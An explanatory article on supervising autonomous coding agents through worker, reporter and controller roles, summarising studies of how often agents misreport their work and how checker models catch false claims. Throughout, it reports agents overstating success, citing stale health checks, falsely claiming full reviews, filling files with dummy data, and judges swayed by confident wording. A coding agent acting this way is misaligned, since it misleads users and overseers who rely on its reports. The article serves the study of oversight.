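# Supervising autonomous coding agents: factual reports, controller decisions and the information passed between them

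## The worker, the reporter and the controller

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on software. A developer types a request, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add, and the agent reads the project's files (its repository), edits them, runs commands and acts on the results. Most developers still read each result and type the next request themselves. An agent can also work for hundreds of steps with nobody watching, but then someone has to find out what it has done, judge whether the job is finished and choose what comes next. One arrangement gives these tasks to other language models. A *reporter* describes the state of the work, and a *controller* reads the description and decides what happens next. The coding agent is called the *worker*.

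### Coding agents, turns and harnesses

A language model produces only text. The ordinary program that turns that text into changed files and executed commands is usually called the *harness*. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. The harness tells the model which tools it may call, carries out each call, adds the output to the conversation and requests the model's next response. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest system in the study, does this in about 100 lines of code: a loop, one tool that runs shell commands, a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and on the number of steps. The largest systems have about a million lines, most of which handle permissions, recovery from failures, cost control and similar tasks.

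A *turn* is one pass through the loop. It consists of a single response from the model, any tool call the model makes, and the recorded result. In a typical turn, the model writes that it will run the tests and calls the tool that runs them, and the harness records the command's output as the *tool result*. The tool result deserves more trust than the model's text because the model doesn't write it, whereas the model can write "all tests pass" without having run any.

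The loop also needs a condition for ending. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026), a review of how practitioners run coding agents, names three common ones: a final response from the model, an achieved goal and a time limit. A final response is a message that contains no tool call, so if nothing else intervenes, the run ends when the model sends one, whether or not the task is finished.

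### Why someone has to decide when a run is finished

Models are not reliable judges of whether a task is finished. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit. The company's engineers changed the harness to compensate, but they warn that such fixes become outdated as models improve, so later models may not have this fault. A more general difficulty comes from the work itself. *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a narrow check may pass while another requirement of the task remains unaddressed, which makes a plausible partial result look complete.

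A run can also go on too long. Lulla and colleagues found that practitioners described endless cycles of attempted fixes, and one loop for repairing failed automated builds that used roughly eight million tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure usage) in 48 hours.

There are other choices besides stopping and carrying on. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a failed test. The harness can return the failure log, but something else must decide whether to revise the code, inspect a dependency, go back to an earlier state, ask for help or give up. Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, describes the same pattern in the tools that people around him were building. A machine picks up a piece of work, attempts it and stops, and a harness then decides whether the work should end there.

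### Where "loop engineering" came from

Osmani (2026) named the practice of building such systems in *Loop Engineering*, published on 7 June 2026, and defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had said in an interview published on 2 June that he no longer prompted Claude and that "my job is to write loops". Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, told developers in a widely read post on 7 June to design loops that prompt their agents.

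Lulla and colleagues trace the practice, which predates its name, to July 2025, when Geoffrey Huntley published the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, a one-line shell script that repeatedly feeds the same prompt file to Claude Code. Each repetition starts with an empty conversation, and progress is saved only in the files. Between March and May 2026, the makers of Claude Code, Codex and other agents built commands for recurring or goal-driven runs into their products. Sceptics call the practice "a renamed cron job", after the Unix utility that starts programs on a schedule. It is still rare in public code. Lulla and colleagues found autonomous loops in 217 of the 36,710 repositories they examined, and no systematic evidence for the benefits that advocates claim.

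Osmani argues in his essay that the most useful structural choice in a loop is to separate the agent that writes from the agent that checks, because the model that wrote the code is "way too nice grading its own homework". Even with this separation, he writes, "done" is still "a claim and not a proof".

Thomas Sheridan's framework of *human supervisory control*, which predates coding agents, describes how a person directs an automated system such as an aircraft autopilot or an industrial robot. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi et al., 2026) sets out its five stages. The supervisor *plans*, by working out goals, constraints and a strategy; *teaches*, by turning the plan into instructions for the machine; *monitors* its progress; *intervenes* when the instructions need revising or the machine needs closer control; and *learns* from the episode for the next plan. A short loop runs from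 intervening back to teaching, and a longer one runs from intervening through learning to planning. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents and reworked the five stages into seven. The new stages included waiting and fixing the code by hand. When the work is divided among a worker, a reporter and a controller, models take over the short loop. The reporter does much of the monitoring, the controller intervenes and writes the new instructions, and the original goal stays with the person who set the task.

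### What each role may read, do and decide

The fullest public description of this arrangement is LoopArena, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that Alibaba's DreamX Team released in August 2026. It measures how well different models perform as controllers by changing only the controller and keeping the worker and the reporter the same. Its rules clearly separate the three roles.

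| Role | May read | May do | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | The task, its own conversation so far, and whatever its tools return from the repository | Edit files, run commands and tests | How to carry out the current assignment, and when to hand back |
| Reporter | A copy of the worker's conversation, and the repository through read-only tools | Read and search files, inspect recorded changes, submit one report | What to include in the report and which turns to cite |
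| Controller | The task, the report, the cited turns, the remaining budget, and its own earlier exchanges | Write one decision; it has no tools | Whether to advance, verify or stop, and what the next assignment is |

Only the worker can change anything. It keeps a single conversation from one assignment to the next, so it remembers what it tried earlier. The controller also has a continuous conversation, made up of the reports it has received and the decisions it has given. The harness creates a new reporter at every pause, gives it a copy of the worker's history and discards it once the report is in. Nothing the reporter writes enters the worker's conversation. The reporter can read the code but cannot run it, so it can establish that a file contains a certain function but not that the function works.

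The worker has less authority to finish here than when it runs alone. A message without a tool call still ends its current assignment, but only returns control to the harness. The controller decides whether the whole task is complete.

The harness connects the worker, the reporter and the controller using fixed rules. It formats the report for the controller and the decision for the worker without calling a model, so it adds no further paraphrasing. It also ends a run after 600 worker turns or two hours of worker time, whichever comes first, and allows at most 128 rounds of report and decision. On LoopArena's full-length tasks, Wang and colleagues recorded averages of 189 to 356 worker turns and 8 to 13 rounds, depending on the controller, or about 23 to 29 turns of unsupervised work per round.

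### One control cycle, step by step

Such a round is a *control cycle*. Wang and colleagues publish excerpts from one in which the worker had to add a secondary configuration store, a second place from which a program could read its settings. The task also involved a "watch mode". The run covered one stage of a longer project, and the code for the earlier stages already existed.

Every supervised run starts with the same instruction, regardless of the controller. The worker must understand the task, find the relevant part of the repository and establish what already exists, without starting on the requested features. If reading the files is not enough, it may run one existing check or write a small temporary test. It finishes by identifying the relevant files, the current state of the code and the most important open question.

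When the worker had done this, it sent a message with no tool call. The harness paused the worker's conversation and started a reporter on a copy of it. A report has four parts: the task and its constraints, the work so far and the current state, the evidence from checks, and what remains open. In the second part, the reporter wrote that the worker had "performed an orientation-only pass as assigned". In the fourth, it wrote, "No implementation work has been performed; all task features remain to be added." The work was going to plan, but someone who read only the first remark might not realise that it had produced no code yet.

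The harness then assembled the *Evidence Packet*, LoopArena's name for the message to the controller. It contains the original task, the four parts of the report, the full text of every worker turn that the reporter cited, and the number of turns used and remaining. Using only this packet, the controller chose *advance*, the action that assigns more work. (The other two are *verify*, which assigns a check, and *stop*, which ends the run.) It instructed the worker to add support for the secondary store when the program validates its settings and when it looks them up outside watch mode, and to preserve existing behaviour. The required outcomes included giving the new source its correct priority among the existing ones and demonstrating the result with focused checks. The assignment left out looking up settings in watch mode, which the task also involved, and covered a part of the job that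 the worker could finish and test before the next report.

The harness checked the decision's format and saved it as a *Loop Contract*, the permanent record of what the controller decided and why. It then added the assignment to the worker's paused conversation as the next user message, and the worker resumed. If the controller had chosen to stop, the harness would have sent the repository to LoopArena's automatic tests instead. The cycle repeats until the controller stops the run, the budget runs out or a technical failure, such as a controller reply that the harness cannot read, ends it.

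### Orchestrators, judges and self-review

Several common designs look similar from outside. Barbaste and colleagues use the word *orchestrator* for a system that coordinates one or more harnesses from above and does no editing itself. Their example, Omnigent, directs eleven different vendors' agents. The supervisory layer in LoopArena also fits this broad definition, but it differs from an orchestrator that only divides up the task. Anthropic built an orchestrator of that kind in an early experiment, in which a first agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks before a coding agent implemented them one feature at a time. In the configuration example, such a system could well have produced the controller's first assignment from the task description alone, because nothing had happened yet. The designs differ at the second assignment, which a controller writes after reading what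 happened with the first.

A judge receives finished work and returns a score, a label or a critique, which nobody has to act on. In LoopArena, the tests that run on the repository after the controller stops serve as such a judge, and the controller never learns their results. The controller, by contrast, produces an instruction that another agent will carry out. A bad score misinforms whoever reads it, while a bad instruction uses up part of a limited budget and may leave the code worse.

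The third arrangement is a single agent that reviews itself. LoopArena includes a version for comparison, *fixed control*, in which the harness repeats the original goal at each pause and the run stops once the worker ends a message with "Goal complete." Supervision by separate roles removes the worker's power to end the run, but it does not guarantee an independent review. LoopArena's reporter is the same model as the worker and reads the same history under different instructions, so it may well miss the same problems. In one of the six line-ups that Wang and colleagues tested, the model Qwen3.7-Plus filled all three roles.

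### A supervisor that reads the work itself

A supervisor can also work without a reporter. *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two language-model roles, a supervisor and a coder. Its task is a standard exercise in particle physics, measuring how often collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce a Higgs boson that decays into two photons. Snakemake, a conventional workflow program, runs the steps of the analysis in a fixed order. It is an orchestrator in the narrow sense and contains no language model. Within each step, the supervisor turns the user's request into instructions, the coder writes a Python script, and the system executes it. If the script fails, the supervisor receives the code, its own earlier instructions and the error message, and writes revised instructions. The design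 allows three corrections before the attempt counts as a failure. The main experiment allowed five, because further attempts in preliminary trials had been expensive and rarely helped.

This supervisor reads the work directly, so a summary can't mislead it, but the system's results were still mixed. In 219 trials of each of three stages, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles, the system succeeded 58% of the time at preparing the data, 88% at separating signal from background and 74% at sorting the events into categories. Of the 93 failures in data preparation, 41 left every data weight at zero and 15 filled the files with dummy data. A script with either fault can run to the end without an error message, and these trials failed even though the supervisor had the code.

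Direct reading is practical there because the supervisor has only a short script and a few revisions to read. A LoopArena worker produces hundreds of turns, each with the full output of whatever command it ran, and a controller that read them all would have to take in nearly as much text as the worker. The reporter's job is to shorten this record. LoopArena does not measure how the shortening affects results, since both of its comparison conditions remove the reporter and the controller together. In principle, though, the controller can miss anything the reporter leaves out, because it sees only the reporter's account and the turns cited there, and has no tools to look further.

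## How far agents' accounts of their own work can be trusted

The history that a reporter has to shorten contains tool results and the worker's *self-report*, which is its own messages about what it has done and how well it went. These messages are short and already in prose, so a reporter can easily repeat them. When an agent runs without a supervisory layer, they may be the only thing anyone reads. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from public repositories whose developers had agreed to log them. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. A developer who works this way may know the change mainly from the agent's closing message.

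### Truth, completeness and success

*Truth* is a property of a single claim. For example, an agent's claim that the tests pass can be checked against its records. *Completeness* is a property of the whole account, which is complete if it leaves out nothing its reader needs. *Success* is a property of the task, which succeeds if the software does what the user asked, regardless of what anyone has written about it.

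An agent can report a failed task accurately or completed work inaccurately. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that wrote, "I'm unable to process this refund as it requires manual approval." The customer got no refund but knew that it still needed approval. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that created four new to-do files and then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10.

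A report can also mislead by leaving things out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review every file in a project. Some agents skipped files and described only what they had found, without claiming a full review or mentioning the files they had skipped.

Yang and colleagues call a claim *unfaithful* if the agent's records contradict it or if it asserts more than they establish. The definition compares the claim only with the records, so an unfaithful claim may turn out to be true. It is still a poor basis for a decision, because the agent had no grounds for it at the time.

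### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most came from chat histories that developers had published with an export tool called SpecStory, and some came from SWE-chat. The language model GPT-5.4 searched each session for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded every episode that the quoted conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Two annotators checked 200 of these by hand and accepted 93% as genuine.

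In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work. This was the third most common complaint, after violated instructions (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%). An episode could fall into more than one category. In one example, a developer asked an agent to verify item by item that a task was complete. The agent answered that all 10 items were in place and that the feature worked. The developer's next message was a database error, caused by a missing column that the feature needed.

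These percentages are shares of complaints, not of all agent reports. The data omit false claims that nobody noticed and those that a developer fixed without complaining. Tang and colleagues looked only for episodes in which a developer had objected, which partly explains why agents corrected themselves unprompted in only about 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints per user message fell, but the share of complaints about misreporting rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and signs of completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure, but they did not test this. The rise is not statistically significant within command-line sessions or editor sessions taken separately. Part of it may therefore come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting makes up 26.66% of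 complaints, compared with 20.36% in editor sessions.

### Four categories of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues traced 1,221 of these misreporting annotations back to the original SWE-chat transcripts. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a particular claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. The records did not establish the relevant state of the work for 56 of those, and they sorted the other 339 into four categories with eleven subtypes. Two authors classified the claims independently and agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.757 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

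| Category | Claims | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The work covers or achieves less than the agent stated | An agent raised a service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent gives a wrong number, action or check result | The agent with ten to-do files reported 14. |
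| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent states a cause or rule that the evidence does not establish | An agent blamed silent audio playback on one component, which no test had isolated. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Real work or a real result belongs to something else | An agent reported that a fix was already in a proposed change. The project had merged that change an hour before the fix existed. |

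A claim can belong to more than one category, so the percentages add up to slightly more than 100.

Agents most often overstated their success by claiming that unfinished work was complete (110 claims). One agent had to replace text boxes with drop-down menus for choosing a domain. It updated one form, built the program without errors and reported, "All changes are in place." The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes.

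In another 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour under a condition that its code did not handle. For example, one task required new, rebuilt and recovered tables to have the same database indexes. Two tests of this passed, but if a table already had a certain kind of key, the code exited before restoring the indexes.

The remaining 56 treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent had to fix missing database tables. It added calls to a set-up routine and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". But the routine discarded every instruction because each began with a comment, and the user saw the same errors after a restart. Another agent predicted, from a test with a simulated client, that a plugin would start normally in the real program.

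Most of the agents in these cases had actually edited files, run checks or pushed commits, but then claimed more than that work supported. Outright invention played a small part. A supervisor who asks only whether the agent did any work would therefore miss most of these exaggerated claims.

The 69.3% describes only claims that a user noticed and an agent conceded. Users discover overstated success by trying the software, but they may never notice a mistaken explanation of a bug's cause if the bug is gone. The other categories could therefore be more common than the table shows.

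### Passing tests and a healthy service

In two of the cases, the evidence was entirely real. The first, which Yang and colleagues label r6748, concerned a *pull request* (a proposal to merge changes into a project) from a contributor's *fork* (a separate copy of the repository). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done."

The user then noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in the fork. The agent tried a different branch name, which changed nothing, before realizing that it was using the wrong repository. It added the fork as a destination, pushed the same merge there, and confirmed that the pull request now contained the commit and could merge cleanly.

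The code needed no further changes when the agent wrote "Done", but the task was unfinished because the user had asked for an updated pull request and the agent had not updated it. The tests could not detect this because they check how the code behaves, not which repository it is in. An automatic judge that counted passing tests would have accepted the work.

In r4587, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production, the live service, was "deployed and healthy". The health result supporting this was for an older commit. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not started, so the healthy service did not include the fix.

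Careful reading of the existing record can correct some false reports, but others call for a new check. In r4587, a reader could have found the mistake in the history, because the commit identifier in the agent's own health result contradicted the report. In r6748, the quickest way to find the mistake was to look at the pull request itself.

### How common unfaithful claims are

To measure how often such claims occur when nobody has complained, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one. They removed reports that were out of scope or that they could not settle, which left 435. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool results that preceded it, and another verified the labels. The annotators counted a claim as unfaithful only if they had evidence against it or could identify an assertion that went beyond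 the records, so a missing test was not enough.

They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The same annotations later served as a test set of 2,356 claims, and the error rates published for that test imply that about 484 of the claims, roughly one in five, were unfaithful. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims can account for at most 148 of those. The rest must come from the 57 reports with three or more, so a reader who finds one unfaithful claim has good reason to doubt the others in the same report.

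The 37.24% figure may be too low for this sample, because some claims remained unresolved and the annotators may have missed others. It does not carry over directly to other settings, because SWE-chat covers early adopters working in public repositories, mostly with Claude Code. Yang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues and the omission study described below all use SWE-chat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate samples.

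A false claim also takes time to sort out. In the cases that users challenged, Yang and colleagues counted an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes. The figures include finishing the neglected work as well as correcting the report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. Excluding the opening complaints, the figure was 30.71%, but software that still didn't work would have annoyed users even if the agent had reported it accurately.

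### Claims of success after a failed task

A transcript alone often doesn't show whether the task succeeded. Advani avoided this problem by using benchmarks in which a program checks the final state of a database. He uses the term *false success* for cases where an agent claims to have completed the task but the database shows that it didn't.

The larger of Advani's two collections comes from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Eight models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. He sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by their wording, and a manual check confirmed 91.5% of a sample of 200. The agent claimed success in 616 failures (36%) and admitted in 753 (44%) that it had not done what the customer wanted. The others were ambiguous. False successes made up about one in sixteen of all runs but more than a third of the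 failures, which are the runs a supervisor most needs to find.

The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model is trained to reason at length before it answers, and its reasoning often explained why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The second collection comes from AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database at the end. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agents had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. This figure is a poor guide to current agents, because the models were old ones such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 and Advani excluded runs that ended without a status. But the result does show that false reports of success are not just a matter of polite phrasing, since the agents chose between two fixed values.

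False successes made up 3% of failures in the telephone company's tasks, compared with nearly half in the airline and shop tasks. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Outside verification may discourage false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from one set of tasks with 15 false successes.

### What a report leaves out

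Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's activity appears in its final message. They used an earlier release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. A language model split each message into separate claims. Simple rules, backed by a second query to the model, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log of tool calls. The researchers defined omission as follows:

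omission = 1 − (logged actions that at least one claim matches ÷ all logged actions)

A score of 0 means the report refers to every action, and a score of 1 means it refers to none. Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the average was 0.906, so the reports referred to about one action in eleven. When a model tried to reconstruct from the report alone how many actions of each type the agent had taken, it scored an average of 0.2 out of 1.

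These numbers look worse than they are, because the method credits each claim with only one action. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. If those claims match four different actions, omission is 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. A four-claim report on such a session cannot score lower, even if one claim, such as "I updated all the configuration files", truthfully covers ten edits. Some omission is also necessary, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log it was meant to replace.

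Omission was also only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so it hardly distinguished good sessions from bad ones. A summary can skip dozens of file reads and searches without harm. An omission is a fault when it hides something that would affect what the reader does, such as a failed check or an unfinished requirement.

The file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues tests for omissions of this more serious kind. They gave twelve recent models five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a review of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context window, and the instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least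 one file in 774 of 1,140 runs.

Another model, which had the list of unread files, then classified the reports on those 774 incomplete reviews. The agent explicitly claimed full coverage in 409 of them (52.8%), left the gap unmentioned in 213 (27.5%) and admitted it in only 152. The models misled their readers in different ways. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews and falsely claimed full coverage in the other 36. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but left the gap unmentioned in 54. A checker that assessed only whether each claim was true would have rated Grok far more highly, although Grok admitted the gap less often.

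Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Agents usually announce their plans, and these plans stay in the history whether or not the agents follow them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined whether final reports resemble the plan more than the work done. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences made up of six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing commands.

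Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops, but reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps appear in the plan in that order, but only the edit appears in the log. The researchers' *repair index* is the share of reported steps that appear in order in the plan, minus the share that appear in order in the log. Here it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The index is positive when the report is closer to the plan and negative when it is closer to what the agent did.

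Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as the work departed from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log better when agents had followed their plans exactly, and to match the abandoned plan better when agents had departed furthest from it.

Some of this correlation may come from the method itself. The researchers use the same log to measure departure from the plan and to calculate the index, so a log that lacks one type of action can raise both numbers. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result, so length is an unlikely explanation, but other explanations remain possible. The six action types are also so broad that a text search and a test run can both count as executing a command, so the index can miss a false claim about tests.

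The finding is still a useful warning for anyone who summarises an agent's history, because an announced step and a completed step can look much alike in the worker's messages. Only the tool results reliably show whether a step was completed.

### Whether another model can catch false claims

If self-reports are unreliable, a supervisor might have a second model check them against the records. Two of the studies tried this, with very different results.

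Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. It reads a complete report together with the history before it, picks out the claims that the history can confirm or refute, and looks for the researchers' four types of error. For each claim, it returns a verdict with the evidence and reasons. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and a single request to find any unfaithful claims.

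FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims in the test set (its *recall*), compared with 59.71% for the baseline. Its macro-F1 was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. F1 combines recall and *precision*, the share of a checker's alarms that are correct, into one score, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference and the baseline did not.

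Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller and older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether the log supported claims that their matching rules could not classify. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts. They found 63 claims unsupported, 37 of which the model had labelled supported. The model made the opposite mistake only 7 times. One claim they found unsupported was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through the test files but never run them. They concluded that the model was too lenient and based no findings on its estimate of how many claims were unsupported.

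| Checker | Model | Unfaithful or unsupported claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | GPT-6 Astra | 86.98% | 90.93% |
| Single request | GPT-6 Astra | 59.71% | 78.75% |
| Log-matching check | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% (26 of 63) | 79% (26 of 33) |

The difference in models can't be the whole explanation, because FaithDetector and its baseline run on the same model and their recall still differs by 27 percentage points. The checker's procedure evidently matters a good deal, although Yang and colleagues did not isolate which part of it was responsible.

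The tasks also differed. FaithDetector could read the report and its history together and reject a claim for going slightly too far. Haiku received a claim and a list of actions that might support it. A model given that task may accept an action that merely looks related, for example by treating a search through test files as evidence that tests passed.

The samples also differed. Yang and colleagues took their claims from ordinary reports and excluded those that the records could not settle. Haiku was tested only on the claims left after the rules had matched those that named a file or command, so many of the easy cases were gone. About 64% of its sample was unsupported, compared with about 21% in the other test. This makes Haiku's alarms look more accurate than they would on ordinary reports, since an alarm is more likely to be right when most claims are unsupported. The human reviewers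 also used different standards. In one study, they needed evidence against a claim or a clear overstatement to fault it, while in the other they judged whether an action in the log supported it. Neither checker has been run on the other study's claims, so it is unknown how much each of these factors contributed.

Yang and colleagues developed the categories, wrote the annotations and built FaithDetector, so, as they acknowledge, the annotations may share the detector's errors. FaithDetector can also be too strict. In one case it rejected a claim that installing a project's packages had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file.

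Advani's experiments suggest why a model might be lenient. He asked five models to read complete tau2-bench runs and judge whether the agent had finished the task. He scored them by the chance that a judge would find a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, and they rated agents that admitted failure as much more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success. The best score was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the record. With the message included, it scored 0.576.

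A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of labelled examples reached 0.83 on new tasks from the same collection, but about 0.69 or less when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. The judges' results do not contradict FaithDetector's, because all five judges are older than GPT-6 Astra and were asked to judge the outcome of a whole run rather than check each claim against the records. The results do suggest that when a reporter reads the worker's messages alongside the tool results, a confident sentence from the worker can influence its judgement even if the same history contains the record that would disprove it.

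## What makes a report factual

A report to a controller is *factual* if every consequential claim in it rests on an observation and goes no further than that observation. A claim is consequential if the controller might decide differently were it false. A statement that the fix works may lead the controller to end the run, whereas the number of files the worker opened seldom matters. In case r6748, the agent that wrote "Done" had passed 225 tests, but those tests did not show whether the pull request had received the merge, so the report went further than the agent's observation.

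Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, tested how well language models stay within this limit. Two models interpreted the recorded results of 16 repository checks. Gao varied whether the record was complete and whether the model also saw the bug description, which made 128 requests. The models gave 122 answers, all with the right verdict on the check. But 16 answers misreported facts from the record and 11 others claimed more than it supported, so more than a fifth of the correct verdicts came with a faulty account. These faults matter to a controller, which uses the account to choose the next assignment, though not to a reader who needs only "pass" or "fail".

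### Four kinds of statement

A reporter works with four kinds of statement, which differ in how much they establish.

| Kind | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker said | "I've fixed the password check." | The worker wrote this and may believe it. |
| What a tool returned | A test command printed "14 passed". | Those 14 tests passed on the code as it stood then. |
| What static inspection shows | The login file contains a length limit. | The file has that content now. |
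| What someone infers | The login page rejects long passwords. | Only as much as the observations and the reasoning support. |

The worker's statements remain weak evidence even when it repeats them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent generates a progress message from whatever is in its context at the time, which may include checklists, earlier messages and summaries of earlier attempts as well as tool output. If an agent reads its own note "tests pass" and writes it again, the repetition is not new evidence that the tests pass.

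A factual report can include inferences. The annotators relied on one when they accepted that a successful package installation had created its usual file. But an inference can end up stated as fact as it passes from one writer to the next. In the case of the silent audio playback, Yang and colleagues found that a delegated assessment had only suggested that one component might not be receiving sound, while the agent's final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio data. A reporter that condenses hundreds of turns can easily make the same change by dropping the word "might".

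*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes NabaOS, a system that labels each claim in an agent's answer as direct tool output, inference, external testimony, absence or ungrounded opinion. Claims of absence deserve a separate label in coding reports too. "No other file uses this function" usually means that a search found nothing, which also happens when the search term is misspelt.

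### How LoopArena's reporter produces a report

Wang and colleagues publish the full instructions for LoopArena's reporter. The harness gives the reporter a copy of the worker's conversation, with each speaker labeled and every worker turn numbered E1, E2 and so on. The accompanying request describes the conversation as source material, because it is full of instructions meant for the worker, which the reporter must not follow.

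The reporter then identifies the current assignment, which is the most recent user message with the heading "Current assignment for this response". Automatic retry notices also appear as user messages, but they do not replace the assignment. If no message has the heading, the reporter must write that the boundary of the assignment is unclear.

Next, it looks for gaps in the history. If important evidence is missing, contradictory or out of date, it can read files, list directories, search the repository's text, and inspect the status and differences recorded by Git, which tracks changes to the code. It makes one of these read-only calls at a time and has at most 50 turns.

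It submits the result through a tool called `round_report`, which takes exactly four pieces of text:

- `task_context_and_constraints` has two labelled parts, one for the user's overall task and one for the current assignment.
- `work_history_and_current_state` begins with the latest assignment, what the worker actually did and the resulting state of the repository. Earlier history appears only if it still matters, and with a label.
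- `verification_and_evidence` covers each important check: what ran, what it returned, what that establishes and where its limits lie.
- `open_issues_and_uncertainty` lists unmet requirements, failed attempts, contradictions and missing evidence.

The output of a failed test belongs under evidence, and the unsolved problem belongs under open issues. Recording both makes the failure harder to overlook in a long list of checks. The report has no field for advice, which the instructions forbid.

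After each claim that needs support, the reporter writes the label of the relevant turn in square brackets. It can cite one turn, several turns or a continuous range such as E12 to E15. The harness copies each cited turn in full into the Evidence Packet. It treats a label without square brackets as ordinary prose and copies nothing for it. If the history has numbered turns, the report must cite at least one.

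Under this arrangement, the reporter does not retype tool output, so it cannot shorten or alter that output. The controller can compare a sentence in the report with the record behind it. But a genuine citation can still fail to support the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence, distinguishes between sources that an agent merely cites, sources that support its claim, and relevant evidence that it omits. Quoting whole turns gives the controller a chance to notice unsuitable evidence, but not omitted evidence.

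### The evidence rules and the errors they prevent

LoopArena's reporter must not generalise a narrow check to a wider suite, a whole repository or a requirement of the task. Gao's study shows why with a subtle example from the web framework Django. Programs often hold output back briefly, and calling `flush` sends it on at once. A Django wrapper around an output stream ignored this call. The official test for the fix writes some text, calls `flush`, writes again and checks whether the underlying stream was flushed at any point. Two runs with a Qwen model produced the same patch, which flushed the stream after every write but did not fix the explicit call. The test passed because the writes had triggered the flushes.

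Gao then cleared the record of earlier flushes before making the explicit call, and the patch failed. The patch also raised an error for output objects that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before. A reporter could factually write that the official test passed, but not that `flush` now works. The reporter might also have noticed the problem by reading the changes, since the new call was in the wrong method.

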